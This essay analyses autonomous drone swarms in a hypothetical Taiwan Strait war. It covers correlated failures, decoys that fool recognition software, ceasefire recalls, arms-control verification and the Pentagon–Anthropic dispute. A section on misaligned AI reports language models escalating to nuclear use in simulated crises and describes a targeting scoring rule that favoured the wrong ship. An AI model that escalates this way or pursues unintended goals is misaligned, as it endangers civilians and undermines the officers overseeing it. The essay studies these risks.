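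If 100 crews each misidentify a ship 5% of the time, independently of one another, about five of them will attack the wrong ship on a typical night. If 100 drones run the same software, and it has the same 5% error rate but fails only in a certain kind of haze, the flaw goes unnoticed on 19 nights out of 20. On the other night, all 100 drones make the mistake.

The average number of errors is the same, but the bad night is far worse, and testers could easily miss it because a ten-night trial would have a 60% chance of never encountering the haze. One advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct every copy once they find the fault, as long as they can still reach the drones.

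An enemy can look for such faults. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who tried to sneak up on a robot that could recognise people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight reached it. The software had learned what people look like when they walk, but a human guard would have noticed the Marine dressed as a tree.

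China would probably recover some drones that failed to explode. Its engineers could then test decoys against the recognition software until they found one that fooled it, and that decoy would probably fool every drone running the same software. If the software ranked landing ships highest, China could also use a few cheap barges with a similar outline to draw drones away from the real ones. Mixing drones with different software would help, though it would make the swarm harder to coordinate.

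### When two systems react to each other

Two programs can each work as designed and still produce a result nobody wanted. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. The first seller kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second kept setting its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

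Something similar could happen in a crisis over Taiwan. Suppose Chinese drones are programmed to chase anything that comes within 5 km of a ship, and American scout drones call in more scouts when something chases them. Every chase brings more drones towards the ship, which sets off more chases. If one side's drones are allowed to fire in self-defence, shooting could begin without an officer on either side deciding to start it.

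In a wargame the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, but this was a single game in which people imagined future machines. Drones and ships also move much more slowly than market prices. Officers might therefore have minutes to intervene where traders have seconds, if they are watching and in contact with their drones.

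### After a ceasefire

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. The next day U-853 torpedoed an American coal ship, the *Black Point*, off Rhode Island, killing 12 people. The submarine's crew may never have received the order.

A swarm makes such an accident more likely because many weapons have to receive the recall. If 200 drones are searching for ships when a ceasefire begins, and each has a 98% chance of receiving the recall, about four will miss it. The chance that at least one will miss it is 98%. A 90% chance of reaching all 200 would require each drone to have about a 99.95% chance of receiving the recall.

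Drones that relay messages to each other could spread a recall quickly. But the enemy would want to send a false one, so the drones must check that the order is real, and a drone that receives a garbled message may have to ignore it. Orchestration makes stopping the attack harder still, because software on the surviving drones can assign another ship to a drone whose target has sunk. Previously, that drone would have had nothing left to attack. Even with a two-hour time limit, the last attack could come nearly two hours after the fighting was supposed to stop.

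The sinking of the *Black Point* did not affect the outcome of the war, because Germany was already beaten. In a war between China and the United States, both leaders would have nuclear weapons. If a Chinese troopship sank with hundreds of soldiers aboard an hour after a ceasefire, Chinese leaders would have to take the American president's word that nobody had ordered the attack.

### Misaligned AI, and what wargames show

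All of these failures can happen without an AI that has aims of its own. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users didn't intend. In software that assigns drones to ships, misalignment would realistically come from a badly chosen scoring rule. The software in the example attacked the ferry because its scoring rule rewarded easy hits. It wasn't trying to prolong the war and couldn't have planned to do so.

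Large language models raise wider concerns because they can reason about opponents and strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline.

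Models also differ considerably. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven of them on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A staff that switched suppliers might therefore get different advice about the same crisis.

Groups of models can develop preferences that their members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name for something. The groups settled on a shared name without central instruction, and sometimes showed a strong collective preference that the agents didn't have when tested alone. A small minority that stuck to another name could then get the whole group to adopt it.

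We can infer little from these results about whether a drone can recognise a landing ship. A target-recognition program takes in an image and outputs a probability. It doesn't reason about an opponent, bargain or choose between war and surrender, and its mistakes come from things like haze, unusual angles and gaps in the training images. Drones in a swarm could also reach a false conclusion by sharing data, but the likely cause is the double counting described earlier, which engineers can find and fix. Even for language models, a game shows how a model plays a fictional leader, which may differ from how it would advise a real one.

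The wargames are more relevant to planning, where the Pentagon does use such models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic says its Pentagon customers have used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The service also cites reports that Claude was used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and says that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The company Scale AI goes further and promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out several steps in a row.

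In the strait, a language model could therefore influence the decision to approve an area long before any drone took off. It might summarise the shipping reports or draft the boundaries of a kill box. An officer would still sign the order, but might not know what the summary had left out.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned who should set limits on such models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted most military uses, refusing only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which Amodei thought AI was too unreliable.

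On 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order against the company, Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. The label usually applies to foreign adversaries, as Vincent explains in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

The government's argument is about command. Todd Blanche wrote as acting attorney general that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". An officer who relies on a model in battle needs to know that its maker won't restrict it halfway through. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

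Anthropic's supporters reply that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. In October, 17 former national security officials of both parties told the appeals court that the label was a pretext for punishing the company's views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had also argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it too risky for other contractors to use.

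The courts have split, partly because Anthropic brought two cases under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

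Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, its technology chief said in Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The break isn't complete, though. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reported that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a more advanced model, and that Trump's June memorandum allows waivers for such cases.

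The same memorandum requires AI companies to get the government's approval before disabling or changing systems that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This addresses the Pentagon's worry that a supplier could withdraw a model in wartime, but not Anthropic's worry about reliability. An engineer who found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would now need permission to fix it.

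## Does China face the same problem, and could the two sides agree on a limit?

China would face part of the same problem. Its warships would have to shoot at incoming drones faster than a crew could approve each shot, and its own drones could lose contact with their operators while hunting moving targets. The American and Chinese presidents may have agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But they published no such promise, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping humans involved in its drones' decisions.

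### "Burn in hell"

Chinese officials publicly ridiculed Hellscape. A defence ministry spokesman said the Americans promoting it "should prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". The PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and suggested that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

Easton, who collected these reactions for the US Naval War College, found that many Chinese military experts take the plan seriously and consider the use of cheap drones in large numbers one of the keys to future war. Some also see Hellscape as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and make it spend money on countermeasures. This view has some support, since Hicks said that one aim of Replicator's secrecy was to create dilemmas for China.

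PLA planners do not seem to believe the "paper tiger" line either. According to *Taming the Hegemon*, a study for the US National Defense University (Wuthnow 2025), they have assumed for decades that American forces would intervene over Taiwan and might strike the Chinese mainland. Easton concludes that Hellscape worries Communist Party leaders, who probably doubt that the United States has made it work. That doubt was reasonable, since only hundreds of Replicator drones had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline.

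The experts' proposed answers include lasers on ships, better intelligence, electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. None of these requires China to use drones that choose their own targets. But more Chinese jamming would give American commanders a stronger reason to use drones that don't need an operator.

### Stopping a swarm

Chinese researchers have described how they would stop a swarm. Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, surveys Chinese military writings from 2019 to 2024. One article divides the swarm's approach into four stages:

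- More than 200 km away, satellites, radars and high-altitude drones look for the swarm and its control stations, and long-range artillery hits the launch sites.
- Between 200 and 50 km, jammers attack the drones' links to their operators and to each other, while air-defence missiles attack the drones.
- Between 50 and 5 km, lasers, microwave weapons, guns and armed drones join in.
- In the last 5 km, rapid-fire guns do much of the shooting, and smoke and false targets confuse the drones that remain.

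Another group of Chinese authors expects a swarm to be "limited or even useless" if its communications fail. That may be true of drones that have to coordinate, but Pettyjohn and Campbell's open-water drones are meant to attack without any communications.

A drone flying at 180 km/h would cover the last 5 km to the ship in 100 seconds. If 100 drones arrived together, the crew would have one second for each, and a person who took a minute over each shot would approve only one. A Chinese captain would therefore have to let the defences fire automatically, as an American captain might with Phalanx or Aegis.

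Even an automatic laser would stop only 20 of the 100 drones if it needed five seconds for each. A microwave weapon can disable several at once, and Chinese researchers think foreign militaries prefer it against swarms for that reason. China displayed a large naval laser, the LY-1, at a parade in September 2025, but that is little evidence of how well it works in sea haze.

### What the PLA writes about its own swarms

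Ditter's main finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. In 2020, authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology assigned swarms tasks in each phase of a landing. Drones would watch the sea during the crossing, jam radars and strike hidden positions during the landing, and later clear a path for the troops. In 2023, authors at the Dalian Naval Academy predicted that drones would be the "killer weapon" against Taiwan, but the three main missions they listed were early warning, reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

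China may have less need than the United States for drones that choose their own targets, because many of its targets in Taiwan, such as runways and fixed radars, can't move. Other targets, such as truck-mounted missile launchers and American ships, are mobile. A 2024 article whose lead author is a PLA engineer calls the mobile threats on and around an island "widely dispersed, highly concealed, and time-sensitive". The team simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed systems, and found that adding drones beyond a certain number did not necessarily help.

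Chinese authors also cite an American simulation in which eight drones attacked an Aegis destroyer and an average of 2.8, or 35%, got through. The earlier example of drones attacking the Chinese fleet assumed that only 15% would get through. If Chinese ships did no better than the simulated destroyer, the attacker in that example would need to launch fewer than half as many drones.

Few of the writings discuss who would decide to fire. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the defence technology university, wants algorithms to process more information than a human operator could. He warns that an enemy might decipher the algorithms, and he recommends separate encryption for different groups within a swarm. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that uncrewed machines were not yet ready to replace most soldiers.

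Other sources point towards more delegation. *Machines in the Alleyways*, a note from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, summarises a magazine article about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for city fighting, perhaps in Taiwan, with minimal human oversight. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a Chinese military newspaper's prediction that air warfare will be "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", which in PLA usage means driven by AI. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank that translated the newspaper article, thought it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". But AI-driven air warfare could still have a person approve each strike.

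### From articles to working weapons

The table separates tests and exercises from ideas and sales claims. The last two rows come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), and the others come from Ditter. CETC is a large state-owned electronics company.

| What happened, or what someone claims | Kind of evidence | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|
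| A truck launches 48 fixed-wing drones, 2020 | CETC test | Not stated |
| A launcher can send up 200 drones, 2021 | State television report of a CETC test | Not stated |
| An army brigade sends a swarm ahead of a landing, 2021 | Exercise by a combat unit | Not stated |
| A command ship directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, 2022 | Journal article | Presumably the ship's staff |
| Uncrewed systems blockade an island, 2024 | Computer simulation | Not stated |
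| One person controls 96 drones | CETC claim | Not stated |
| A module gives small attack drones "autonomous target recognition" | Small company's claim | Possibly the drone |

Only the 2021 exercise involved a combat unit. The brigade used small rotary-wing drones, some for scouting, some for jamming and some for suicide attacks. The exercise is good evidence that the PLA was practising with swarms, but not that the drones could choose targets. CETC's claim about 96 drones and DARPA's test with about 100 robots both concern directing machines, not judging targets.

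### Would the Party trust a machine?

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the Chinese state, and in larger units a political commissar shares command with the military commander. Leaders who insist on that much supervision might be reluctant to let a drone decide whom to attack. The command-ship design in the table fits this preference, since every sensor sends its data to the ship and the ship directs every vehicle. But the ship would be an obvious target, and sinking it or jamming its links would leave the drones without orders.

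The Party's distrust of officers could also make machines more attractive. A PLA slogan, the "Five Incapables", criticises officers who can't judge a situation, understand orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises, according to Taipei Times (2025). The PLA introduced a new training system in 2021 partly to correct such faults. Party leaders might trust a drone programmed in Beijing, which can't defect, more than a captain who has to improvise.

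Central control and autonomous weapons are therefore compatible. A headquarters could set the search area, class of target and time limit, then let the drones search without involving any junior officer. This would keep political authority at the top but remove human judgement at the point of attack.

### Must each side delegate because the other will?

People in both countries cite the other side's progress as a reason to hurry. In 2021, a Chinese defence technology journal called for faster work on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American advances. The National Defense University article on autonomous weapons similarly argued that the United States must field such weapons to win. The full argument has three premises: the faster side wins, the rival will let machines decide, and machines can do the job well enough. If all three are true, a side that keeps a person in charge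 will lose.

The claim about speed is strongest for defence, where a crew may have one second per drone. It is weaker for attacks on ships, because ships take hours to cross the strait. In those attacks, lost contact is a bigger threat to human approval than lack of time, unless the attacks come close together.

Each side has some evidence that the other will delegate decisions to drones, but it consists mainly of research, advertising and permissive rules. Americans can cite Chinese articles about autonomous swarms, while Chinese readers can cite Directive 3000.09 and think-tank plans for kill boxes. Neither side has public proof that the other has fielded a drone that would search the strait for ships.

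The weakest evidence is for the claim that delegation works. In Ukraine's successes with terminal guidance, people picked the targets, and no navy has shown in combat that a cheap drone can pick the right ship in a crowded strait.

These doubts determine whether an agreement could hold. The table shows one country's results, using invented numbers where higher is better. Its rival faces the same choices.

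| What the rival does | Result of keeping control | Result of delegating, if it works | Result of delegating, if mistakes cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Delegates | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If delegation works, it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore delegate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had kept control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking it.

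If the penalty for mistakes is 3 points, each country does best by copying its rival. Keeping control is then the better choice if a country thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it sees a 60% chance of that, for example, keeping control gives an average of 4.0 points and delegating gives 3.8. A credible agreement could hold under those conditions. A limit would become harder to keep as the technology makes fewer mistakes.

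A country need not delegate decisions to machines even if its rival does. The Chinese proposals that Easton describes, for example, would counter American drones with lasers, jammers and attacks on supplies.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The closest precedent for a limit is an agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* describes it as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give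 AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise was easy to make because neither side had to change its plans.

Xi raised the subject again at the White House on 24 September 2026, urging that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The quoted passages do not define an incident or mention weapons. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work could be more useful than the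 AI channel in a war scare over Taiwan.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

No written statement released after the talks recorded this promise. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes to Xi alone the view that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. The leaders may have reached an understanding they chose not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a more specific promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*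 (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

### What would the promise require of a drone?

In describing the agreement, Bessent referred to "any military decisions", but he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

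Suppose an American commander approves a kill box for six hours and launches 200 drones to search it for landing ships. The attack would satisfy the narrow version of the promise because a person started it, even if nobody could contact the drones again. The broad version would forbid the attack because each drone selects which ship to hit without human involvement.

The broad version would also cover automatic defences if their software counts as AI. Neither navy is likely to give those defences up, so the broad version would need an exception for them. Without one, both governments would probably fall back on the narrow version, which would allow nearly everything in the Hellscape proposals.

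The term "super intelligence" creates another gap. A drone with a simple radar that steers towards any large echo might not count as AI, although it is more likely than a drone with good recognition software to hit a ferry. A useful promise would have to cover what the weapon does, whatever technology it uses.

China's definition is also narrow. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it was concerned about, including operating without human control for the whole task, being impossible to stop once started, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that disarms itself after six hours and never changes its software would probably fall outside that definition. China could therefore sincerely support human control and still build drones that search for ships.

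### Could either side check?

Inspectors can count missile silos and bombers, but the difference between an autonomous drone and a semi-autonomous one may be a setting in its software. The main difficulty would be that the owner could load banned software an hour after inspectors left. Inspectors could detect a banned mode that was already installed by checking a small sample. If 5% of a large drone force had the mode, examining 60 drones at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

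Both countries would also refuse to show each other the software, because seeing it would help the other side design decoys. They could instead exchange a digital fingerprint of each approved version, which reveals almost nothing about the code. After an incident, a country could show the code and prove that it matched the fingerprint, but this would not prove that the drone involved had been running that code.

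Rules about behaviour are easier to check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons, and each navy could see when the other broke the rules. A similar agreement might keep armed drones a set distance from the other side's ships in peacetime. It could also require both sides to announce danger zones in which drones might attack.

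The two sides could also agree on time limits, which reduce the risk of an attack after a ceasefire. Each side therefore has a reason to adopt them whether or not the other does. A country could cheat by setting a longer limit, but a late attack would be evidence that it had.

The incident channel could help after a mistake if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Even if the other side answered, the caller could not prove over the phone that a drone had acted without orders.

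Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen promise in writing.
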